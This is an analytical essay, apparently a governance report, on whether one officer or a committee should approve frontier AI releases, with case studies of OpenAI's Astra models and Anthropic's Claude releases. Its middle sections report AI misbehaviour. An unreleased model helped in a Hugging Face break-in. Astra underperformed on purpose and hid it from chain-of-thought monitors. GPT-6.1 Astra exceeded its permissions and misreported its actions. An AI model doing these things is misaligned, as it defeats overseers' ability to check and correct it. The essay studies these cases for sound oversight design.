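Who bears the harm seems to affect who must be independent more than it affects how many people decide. A captain shares the passengers' danger, which is a good reason to trust the captain's judgement about a storm. A drug company's executives do not take the experimental drug, so outsiders monitor the safety of the patients who do. The Thiokol managers who recommended launching Challenger were in Utah and did not share the crew's danger.

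The shuttle fits this pattern badly. NASA had weeks to consider each flight and the evidence was often disputed, yet one official made the decision. Griffin explained that requiring unanimity would leave the administrator with nothing to decide except how to keep everyone happy. That is a fair objection to unanimity but not to a majority vote, which would have produced the same launch in 2006 because nearly everyone polled was in favour.

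By these measures, deciding whether to release Kestrel is more like approving a new medicine than certifying a batch. The company has weeks to decide, there is no settled test, and most of the people at risk work outside the company. Stopping a training run after a break-in is closer to responding to a nuclear emergency.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference is that AI has no settled safety standard. A Qualified Person can reject a batch because it contains 80% of the specified dose, but if Kestrel solves 40% of the biology problems, there is no agreed limit to compare that with. The company chose the problems and the threshold, and the officer has to judge whether they are meaningful measures of risk. Requiring the officer to sign as a Qualified Person does, without a comparable specification, would make the officer personally responsible for an answer that science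 cannot yet provide.

The other industries also have an outside body that can refuse permission. A drug company needs a marketing authorisation, a power station needs a licence, and an airline needs certificates for itself and its aircraft. In a review of US aircraft certification, the Department of Transportation (2020) describes certification as one of several protections, along with training, inspections and backup systems, that can stop a chain of events from ending in an accident. None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU requires a licence for each model before release.

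Outside regulators do not guarantee safety. The NRC sometimes favoured the industry it regulated, and the US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' own staff do some certification work on its behalf. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* came from a review of that practice, which Congress ordered in 2020 after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed. Even so, a regulator can still say no after the company's officer has said yes. At an AI company, the officer or committee often has the final say, so a weakness in the internal arrangement matters more than it would at an airline.

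AI companies also have less experience to learn from. Griffin could draw on 114 flights with the same ramps, whereas a new frontier model may differ from its predecessor in ways nobody has measured. Unlike an O-ring, a future model might also recognise when it is being tested.

Griffin's best argument for flying STS-121 was that the crew could shelter and wait for rescue. The worst AI risks have no good equivalent to that fallback, since nobody could recover a stolen copy of Kestrel, for example.

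## What happened when AI companies had to decide?

AI companies have already made several decisions like the one about Kestrel, and in some cases held the model back. An outsider judging how well a company decided would want to know what evidence people had, who advised, who decided and whether anybody objected. Companies now publish a great deal about the evidence but much less about the people involved.

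### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI already shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor, before it had a safety framework. This board had to approve powerful models before their release. Disputes about whether products had that approval helped turn some of OpenAI's directors against Sam Altman, the chief executive.

Helen Toner was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. She said on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Altman, *The Optimist*, gives an example. At a meeting in late 2022, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

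Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the safety board's review. Hagey writes that OpenAI's independent directors learned of this from an employee, after a six-hour meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. When the New York Times asked about the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied using an OpenAI model. It later confirmed that it had used one and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

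The 2023 dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go to the safety board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied it. She later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that, as she understood it, Altman's statement was untrue.

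OpenAI's main public reply to Toner came from Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board after Altman's return. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that concerns about product safety or security had not been behind Altman's dismissal. His reply addressed the directors' motives but not whether the safety board had approved the additions to GPT-4, a question its minutes could settle.

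Toner and Murati had both fallen out with Altman, so their accounts deserve some caution. But Microsoft had no such motive when it corrected itself, and its correction supports the most serious allegation, that a model reached users without review.

These disputes provide little evidence about whether a committee judges risk well, because some of the products never reached the committee. An accountable officer would have been just as easy to bypass. The directors' mistake was to rely on somebody's word that an approval existed, much as TSB's board relied on attestations about its computer supplier. Toner discovered the problem by asking for the document. In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, as with Kestrel 1.1, much depended on who could rule that an update needed no review.

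### OpenAI rates Astra as Critical

By 2026 OpenAI had replaced these arrangements with its Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Astra has been the framework's hardest case so far.

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack capability. It explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this conclusion only the night before, from a few days of test results and the opinions of experts. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

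According to its announcement, OpenAI tightened its controls because nobody could show that Astra was below the threshold, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger was unsafe. The change came within days of the first worrying results. The announcement attributes the conclusion only to "us", so it doesn't show whether a committee or an executive made the decision.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met this definition.

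Astra's 100% score on a test of exploiting known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine was hard to interpret, because it had probably seen some of those flaws in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI's staff therefore built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did well on that test too, and while taking it found two flaws that nobody had reported.

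OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, supervising it without giving hints. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

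Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for such abilities, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges of Irregular's hardest type, which use real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the most difficult group.

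Irregular's results could have supported a respectable case against the Critical rating. OpenAI took the more cautious view even though the rating required safeguards during development as well as at release. Constantin estimated that the new monitoring required about 20% more computing. OpenAI's decision is some evidence against the worry that a company will always find a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. The evidence would be stronger if the rating had kept Astra off the market for longer, but OpenAI released it less than four weeks after its first warning.

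During those weeks OpenAI also delayed training. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Fortune (2026) reported that the company deactivated the unreleased model that had helped to break into Hugging Face.

### Who approved Astra?

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The best evidence of who decided is in the system card, where OpenAI explains that an internal report on the safeguards informed the SAG's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination that these safeguards are sufficient for Astra's public launch". An executive therefore made the decision after hearing from a committee, as the framework requires.

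The card's sentence doesn't state whether that executive was the chief executive or a delegate, or whether and how the SAG's members were divided. The most natural reading is that the committee and the executive agreed, which makes Astra a poor test of what happens when they disagree.

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that research vice-president Amelia Glaese and researcher Fouad Matin briefed reporters on Astra two days before its release. Either may have advised on the decision, but the briefing does not show who had the authority to make it.

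Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a report by the technology site TechCrunch, writes instead that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) makes the final decision on whether to release new models such as Astra. If so, OpenAI is much closer to deciding by committee than its framework suggests.

The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, has described a more limited power to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", according to Fortune (2025). He would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

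These accounts may be compatible. If leadership approves a model and the SSC can then object, a journalist could fairly say that the committee has the final decision, and Kolter that it requests delays. However, Сизов's article describes the SSC's authority in general and does not report a vote on Astra, so it is weak evidence that the SSC cleared the release. The system card is better evidence that an executive cleared it.

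Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, joined the SSC six days after the release. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board the committee belongs to, also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, outsiders can partly judge Astra's safeguards, which other organisations tested, but can judge almost nothing about how the SSC used its powers.

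Without a dated approval, it is also unclear whether OpenAI's leadership approved Astra before testing finished. In a post on 1 September, OpenAI said it believed that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, but that a new round of internal attacks on them was still under way. The system card, published two days later, reported that staff had completed new rounds and fixed the weaknesses they found. If leadership approved Astra before the last results arrived, it was relying on unfinished tests, as TSB did. If it approved Astra afterwards, the 1 September post described an expectation.

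### What the approvers accepted

The evidence in favour of releasing Astra was substantial. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used tricks to get help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses for customers, tried in 56% of the tests.

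Other results had worsened. Staff and automated monitors watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to include anything incriminating in it.

In one test, researchers told each model to do badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught nearly every case with GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer than 11% with Astra. In a similar test with programming tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's cases. OpenAI concluded in the system card that the company would probably be unable to catch the model reliably if it tried to hide its abilities this way.

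This finding weakens the others, because a model that can hide its abilities without detection could make any of the reassuring test results misleading, including those for biology, where Astra stayed below the Critical level. OpenAI reasonably answered that Astra had evaded the monitors mostly when researchers instructed it to, and that in other tests it broke security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in one experiment, telling Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, made it write down less of its reasoning and made its attacks harder to catch from the chain of thought alone, though a monitor that could also see its actions still caught every attack.

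The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. With limited time, the institute could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about whether the model actually evades monitors. Either a committee or a single officer might have used this gap as a reason to wait.

OpenAI also revised parts of the system card after the launch, adding on 9 September that the absence of observed failures did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings. The approvers may well have known this on 3 September, since they had a fuller internal report, but readers of the card's first version saw less of the uncertainty.

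Before the final decision, someone also has to decide where to set the limits on the tests, as OpenAI did for biology. It used four tests, three of them new, to judge whether Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra came closest on a test of predicting how changes to a harmless virus affect its assembly, where it scored 0.528. OpenAI had provisionally set the limit at 0.600, with advice from internal and external experts. If the limit had been 0.500, the file sent to the executive would have contained a warning. Whoever sets such a limit has considerable influence over the decision, but probably doesn't think of it as authority over the release.

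OpenAI also set different limits for different users. It gave the public a version of Astra that refuses most advanced cybersecurity work, and offered more freedom to security teams it had vetted, beginning with a small group of testers. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With the vetted teams' access, it completed 92%. This arrangement let OpenAI block less defensive work without loosening the safeguards for everyone else.

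### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the reasons were that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. A model that exceeds its permissions is dangerous, and it is harder to correct if it also misreports its actions.

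These results were easier to act on than most, because OpenAI could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which it had released weeks earlier. Kestrel's officer, by contrast, has to decide whether an isolated score means that the model is too dangerous. Stopping was also easier for OpenAI because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. The same people might not as readily stop a model that had no predecessor, or one that a rival had already surpassed.

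Jain's public role does not show that she made the decision. CBS News, Kanchwala and Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) all attribute it to OpenAI. Under the framework, the SAG, leadership or the SSC could have been the first to say no.

It is harder to tell who refused a model than who approved one. A model is released only if everyone with the power to stop it lets it through, including whoever decides last, but any one of them could be responsible for a refusal. The team that built GPT-6.1 Astra might have withdrawn it after seeing the scores, leaving the SAG nothing to recommend and leadership nothing to approve. Unless OpenAI describes the sequence of events, the decision is evidence that the company can stop a model, but not that its committee or its executive did so.

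Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects to a private company making it. His objection is reasonable, since OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing standard and judged the result, and could have judged it differently. The objection applies equally to an officer and a committee. A regulator with the power to refuse approval would address it better, though for now a regulator would depend heavily on the company's own tests.

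### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced a similar choice in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards (AI Safety Level 3) for models that crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, crossed that threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It released the model with the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

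The policy in force at the time gave this decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), Jared Kaplan. Kaplan explained the reasoning to Time magazine and said the company wanted to lean towards caution in unclear cases. This is the clearest example at any of the three companies of what supporters of an accountable officer have in mind, because a named person with written authority over the decision defended it in public.

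Even here, the public learned what Kaplan thought but not how he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reached agreement. If they disagreed at first, it would be useful to know who was more cautious. If they agreed from the start, the case shows two people applying a rule, but not whether the RSO could have resisted a chief executive who wanted to launch with weaker protection.

Anthropic had also changed the standard eight days before the release. Its revised policy no longer required the stronger security measures to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual access and skill. Anthropic may have had good reasons, because protecting a model from its own developers is extremely difficult. But a rule constrains decision-makers less if they can propose changing it a week before they have to apply it.

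Claude Opus 4 and Astra therefore followed much the same path under different decision-making arrangements. In both cases the company could not rule out a dangerous capability, so it strengthened the safeguards and went ahead. The rule that doubt counts against the model seems to have mattered at least as much as who applied it.

### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic went further in April 2026 by giving its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those organisations used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Mythos-class models became generally available in June.

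Anthropic explained in the model's system card that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require this decision, which makes it harder to credit to the formal arrangement. The RSO has a general duty to approve deployments, so presumably approved the limited release. But whoever proposed keeping the model from everyone else was using judgement that went beyond what the policy required.

Amodei has since cited the delay of Mythos as evidence of Anthropic's good faith. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed nine reasons to doubt the company, including its abandonment of an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's reply, which listed decisions that had cost the company money, including the delay and strong filters against biological misuse. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three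 of Calvin's examples better.

Amodei also acknowledged that a sceptic could suggest an ulterior motive for each item on his list. Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic was scheming, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced its decision in several cases, including some the public could not see. For example, a company might limit access to a model partly because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone. An outsider would need to know how much the alternative would have earned before crediting the RSO or the chief executive with a brave decision.

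Anthropic's risk reports provide a more regular record. The chief executive and the RSO had to approve the August 2026 report, so its publication is reasonable evidence that both agreed with its conclusion, but poor evidence of how closely either examined the argument. Mowshowitz notes that METR, an outside reviewer, questioned the methods behind one of the reports but agreed that the risk was low. This gives a reader who trusts METR's judgement some independent reason to think that the two approvers were right, even if part of their reasoning was weak.

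### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he added that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, while smaller-scale research continued. No particular incident had prompted the delay.

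Amodei's announcement is good evidence that the chief executive supported the pause, but the RSO's role is harder to establish. If releases need approval from both, Amodei could hold models back without the RSO's agreement. The RSO might have asked for the pause, helped to design it or simply been told about it, and Amodei's essay would probably read much the same in each case.

Anthropic has said it will resume releases when its filters against misuse improve, so someone will have to decide when they have improved enough. That decision does need two consents, at least on the natural reading. If the company then publishes what the RSO concluded and why, the restart will reveal more about Anthropic's arrangement than the pause did.

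The pause also shows an advantage of giving one person a lot of authority. A chief executive can commit the company to a costly delay without persuading a majority of colleagues, who may prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. The same authority lets the chief executive end the delay. The delay may have only a modest effect on the wider race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the pause in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

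### Google DeepMind and the meaning of "release"

Google's general rule suggests that the Launch Review forum approved Gemini 4, but a record of who attended and which results they saw would be stronger evidence of how the decision was made.

In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a model card, the document in which a company normally reports its safety tests. Google said it considered the release experimental, and published a card about three weeks later. Even though Google called the release experimental, the public could already use the model, and could presumably misuse it.

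Without the model card, nobody outside Google could check the decision while a check might still have made a difference. Google may have completed its tests before the launch, so the missing card does not prove that the forum approved the model carelessly. The case resembles the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, because in both a label affected how much scrutiny the model received at first.

### Do these cases favour either arrangement?

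The table covers the main decisions since 2022. Its last column gives the best evidence of who made each one. In several rows, that evidence is a general rule or an announcement.

| Decision | What happened | Best evidence of who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Microsoft tested it on users | Microsoft confirmed that the joint safety board had not reviewed it |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Release with stronger safeguards | The policy named the chief executive and the RSO, and the RSO explained the decision |
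| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Selected organisations only | Anthropic announced it as a company |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Release, with limits on cybersecurity work | OpenAI credits the SAG's recommendation and "leadership's" determination |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No release | OpenAI announced it as a company, and the head of safety systems gave reasons |
| Anthropic's next models, 2026 | Training delay and release pause | The chief executive announced it |
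| Gemini 4, 2026 | Release | Google's general rule points to the Launch Review forum |

Having one decision-maker makes public accountability possible, but the company still has to say who that person is. Kaplan's example could support the case for an accountable officer, because Kaplan had the authority and defended its use. OpenAI also gives the final decision to one person, but its account of Astra refers only to "leadership".

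Both decisions about Astra came from a company where a committee reviews the evidence, which a supporter of committees could cite in their favor. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the SAG changed anyone's mind. If leadership would have limited Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, the committee added work but no safety. It may have been OpenAI's most important safeguard, though, if it talked leadership out of releasing both without restrictions.

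The companies' willingness to stop models is encouraging, but some of the models they stop may be safe. In the earlier example of five judges, where one model in ten is unsafe, a lone officer would stop 25 of every 100 models, of which only 7 would be unsafe. A committee deciding by majority would stop about 14, of which about 8 would be unsafe. Someone who counted only how many models each stopped would therefore prefer the officer, even though the committee would stop more unsafe models and fewer safe ones.

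Counting how often each arrangement decides correctly would be better, but there have been far too few decisions. If an officer released 30% of unsafe models and a committee released 16%, a researcher would need about 140 unsafe models for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If one model in ten were unsafe, that would mean about 1,400 decisions under each arrangement. The researcher would also have to know which models were unsafe, and companies often cannot tell.

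The available cases are also a biased sample. Companies have more reason to publicise a model they held back for safety than one they approved over an adviser's objection. The disputes about the Deployment Safety Board became public because directors and employees fell out with the chief executive and later talked. Other companies could have had the same disputes but kept them private because colleagues stayed on good terms.

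Circumstances changed along with the arrangements for deciding. OpenAI delayed Astra and withheld its successor in about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, while the company was tightening its controls and reporters were asking about them. It had also reportedly broken up its Preparedness team, though OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (OECD, 2026) classed the reported breakup as a hazard. A worried company may make careful decisions under almost any arrangement. A better comparison would follow one company through a change in who decides, while its tests, rivals and recent accidents stayed roughly the same.

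## How can an officer and a committee be combined?

Nobody has run that comparison, and companies have to approve models in the meantime. An AI company could combine an officer and a committee in several ways. Airlines already pair an accountable executive with a safety review board.

An example of a doubtful release shows how the arrangements differ. Suppose a model called Kestrel is due for release in two weeks when a tester finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past its biology safeguards. Engineers fix the fault in a day, but testing the fix properly would take a month. The company has a safety officer and a committee of five. Three members think the fix is good enough, while the virologist and the security engineer want the full test first. The officer agrees with those two, but the chief executive wants to launch.

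### One release under four designs

The company could let the officer decide after reading the committee's written advice. OpenAI's written rule is roughly this, with the chief executive as the officer. In Kestrel's case, the committee advises release by three votes to two, but the officer finds the two dissents more convincing and holds the model back. The virologist's argument therefore affects the outcome even though she was outvoted. If the committee had instead voted three to two to wait and the officer had been satisfied, the officer would have released Kestrel against the committee's advice.

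If the committee decides instead, it releases Kestrel, and its named chair has to explain the release to the board, which is awkward if the chair was one of the two who wanted to wait. It would be fairer to make each member answer for their own vote and the chair for how the committee worked, including whether everybody read the dissents before voting. An unlimited power to postpone a vote until the work was done would in effect give the chair a veto, so the company might allow one postponement of up to a month, which in this case is long enough to test the fix.

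If the officer and the chief executive must both approve a launch, which is the natural reading of Anthropic's policy, the officer's refusal delays Kestrel. The chief executive can't launch it alone, but can spend the next month asking the officer to reconsider. The committee has no formal power under this arrangement, so if the officer were satisfied, the two could release Kestrel even if all five members objected.

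The company could also let either the officer or the committee stop a release, and let the chief executive appeal to the board. If the committee cleared Kestrel but the officer stopped it, the chief executive would have to persuade the board to allow the release.

The table shows what happens to Kestrel, and what would happen if the officer and the committee swapped opinions. The percentages are based on the earlier error rates (each person objects to 70% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones) and on the assumption that everyone judges independently.

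| Design | Officer wants to wait, committee votes 3–2 to release | Officer wants to release, committee votes 3–2 to wait | Unsafe models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides on written advice | Kestrel waits | Kestrel goes out | 16% if the officer follows the majority, 30% if the officer ignores it | 6% or 20% |
| Committee decides, chair answers | Kestrel goes out | Kestrel waits | 16% | 6% |
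| Officer and chief executive must both consent | Kestrel waits | Kestrel goes out if the chief executive agrees | 9% | 36% |
| Officer or committee can stop it, before any appeal | Kestrel waits | Kestrel waits | 5% | 25% |

### What a second consent adds

If two independent judges must both approve a release, they let an unsafe model through 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). They approve a safe one 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the company holds back the other 36%. Compared with a lone officer, dual approval cuts unsafe releases by more than two-thirds but nearly doubles needless delays.

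Giving vetoes to the officer and the committee reduces both kinds of mistake, because a majority of five independent people makes fewer of each than a chief executive judging alone. But it requires six careful readers instead of two.

These gains depend on people deciding independently. Suppose that whenever the chief executive approves a model, an officer with doubts drops them half the time. Dual approval then releases 19.5% of unsafe models, so half the gain is lost. If the officer always defers, the figure returns to 30%, even though both people still sign. Two people who never defer to each other can release just as many unsafe models if they trust the same faulty test.

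Adding a second check can also make people less careful with the first. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on such a board to do it. Dual approval is less vulnerable to this than a majority vote. It would do better than one careful officer unless each person's chance of objecting to an unsafe model fell to about 45%, whereas a committee of five would lose its advantage at 61%.

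### An appeal can undo a veto

Suppose the chief executive appeals every time the officer or the committee stops a model, and the board judges each model afresh, with the same error rates as an officer. The board would clear 30% of the unsafe models that the officer or the committee had stopped. Overall, the company would release about 33% of its unsafe models, slightly more than if one officer decided alone, with no appeal.

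A board that reads a summary between other agenda items is unlikely to judge a model better than the officer did. It should therefore decide a narrower question, such as whether new evidence answers the objection. In Kestrel's case, the directors could ask whether anybody has tested the fix, learn that nobody has, and send the model back.

The company could also make it harder for its directors to overrule a veto. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier describe a possible contract under which a company's directors could override an outside ethics board only by the same voting majority that the ethics board had reached. Under this rule, if a committee voted unanimously to stop Kestrel, the directors would have to be unanimous to overrule it.

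### What the published proposals recommend

The published proposals focus more on keeping certain jobs separate than on who has the deciding vote. The EU code of practice separates oversight, ownership, support and assurance. A board committee oversees how the company manages risk. Executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research, own the risk and must manage it. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or product development. Auditors assure the board that the system works.

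At Kestrel's company, the head of research could not treat Kestrel's dangers as the safety officer's problem. The code's division of roles also raises a question about Anthropic's decision to make its chief science officer the RSO. He would presumably own the risk, so somebody outside research would need to monitor it.

Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, propose a similar split in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). Named senior managers own particular risks and follow go or no-go rules, while a senior committee focuses on risk decisions. A chief risk officer runs the process and challenges the managers but does not make the decisions. Campos and colleagues argue that advisers have a conflict of interest if they also decide, and that managers without a separate adviser tend to give in to deadline pressure.

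This is a serious objection to a safety officer who approves models, because an officer who has approved Kestrel is badly placed to criticise the approval. But a company can ignore a risk officer who only advises, much as NASA's administrator overruled his safety chief in 2006. A veto is a reasonable compromise. An officer who can stop Kestrel but can't launch it keeps most of a critic's independence, and the chief executive can't ignore their objections. Campos and colleagues do not recommend a veto.

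Campos and colleagues propose rules that would leave the officer and the committee less to argue about. In one fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skill needs a certain level of security, chosen to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the company can't provide that security, development stops until it can. They accept that linking test scores to risks this precisely is still difficult.

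In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, who also co-wrote the paper on ethics boards, applies a model common in banking. Managers who build the products form the first line and manage the risks. Specialists in the second line support and challenge them, and internal auditors in the third check everyone's work and report to the board. Schuett advises against splitting the managers' final responsibility between two executives, because this can dilute it.

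He also reports criticisms of the model, including that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is" and that the specialists may see only what the managers choose to show them. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% said that their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He still thinks it could help AI companies, especially because auditors might find safety practices that look good on paper but don't work.

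As a simpler addition, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic require board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. For those models, nobody would then have to judge whether an argument about rivals had played a "major role" in the decision.

### The details that decide whether a design works

An officer or committee member whom the chief executive can dismiss has a weak veto under any of the four designs. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier think a company should need a special majority and a special reason to remove a member of an ethics board, and should never remove one over a decision on the merits of a case. They also prefer a board that appoints its own new members, since the company could otherwise change the board's direction over time. Self-appointment suits an outside body better than a company committee, which could gradually fill with people who agree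 with each other. The directors, rather than the chief executive, could appoint a company committee.

A committee also needs the right to review a decision before the company makes it. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Their protest was public and probably embarrassing for Axon, but they could no longer vote on the company's later products.

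If committee members write down their opinions before they talk, the virologist might note that the engineers had tried the fix only in English. Everyone who decides later should then receive her dissent in her own words. A summary such as "some members raised concerns" would leave out the fact that might change the officer's mind.

The company also has to decide beforehand what happens when evidence is missing. If committee members can't agree or too few attend, the model is released if the committee has to vote to stop it, but waits if the committee has to vote to approve it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn that requiring too large a majority or too many members present can bias a board towards inaction, but how dangerous inaction is depends on whether the model is released by default.

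The EU code makes no-go the default, because a company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If Kestrel's company counted the untested fix as missing evidence, Kestrel would be held back under all four designs, so a good default can matter more than who decides.

If the default is no-go, however, a committee can block a model by doing nothing, so it needs a deadline. If it hasn't decided within, say, ten working days of receiving a complete file, the case could go to the board. OpenAI addresses the same problem by letting its leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Sending the case to the board would prevent indefinite delay without giving the decision to an executive who may want to launch.

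Finally, anyone who overrules a recommendation should explain why to the board and to the people who made it, preferably before the release. OpenAI comes close to this. Its written justification for accepting a model's risks draws on the SAG's recommendations, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* does not specifically require it to explain why it departed from them. One sentence would often be enough. If Kestrel's chief executive wrote "the fix passed the quick tests", the directors would at least know to ask about the full test.

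### What outside assessors can see

Any of these designs could still fail if everyone relies on evidence from the team that built the model. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside assessors work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and learn little about how well the company monitors its models.

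Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment, work space in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Outside reviewers can see much more than they can publish. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

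*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of why this access matters. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference is important because version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at a model that could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one.

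OpenAI's programme is more limited. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

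Each assessor has a different task. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

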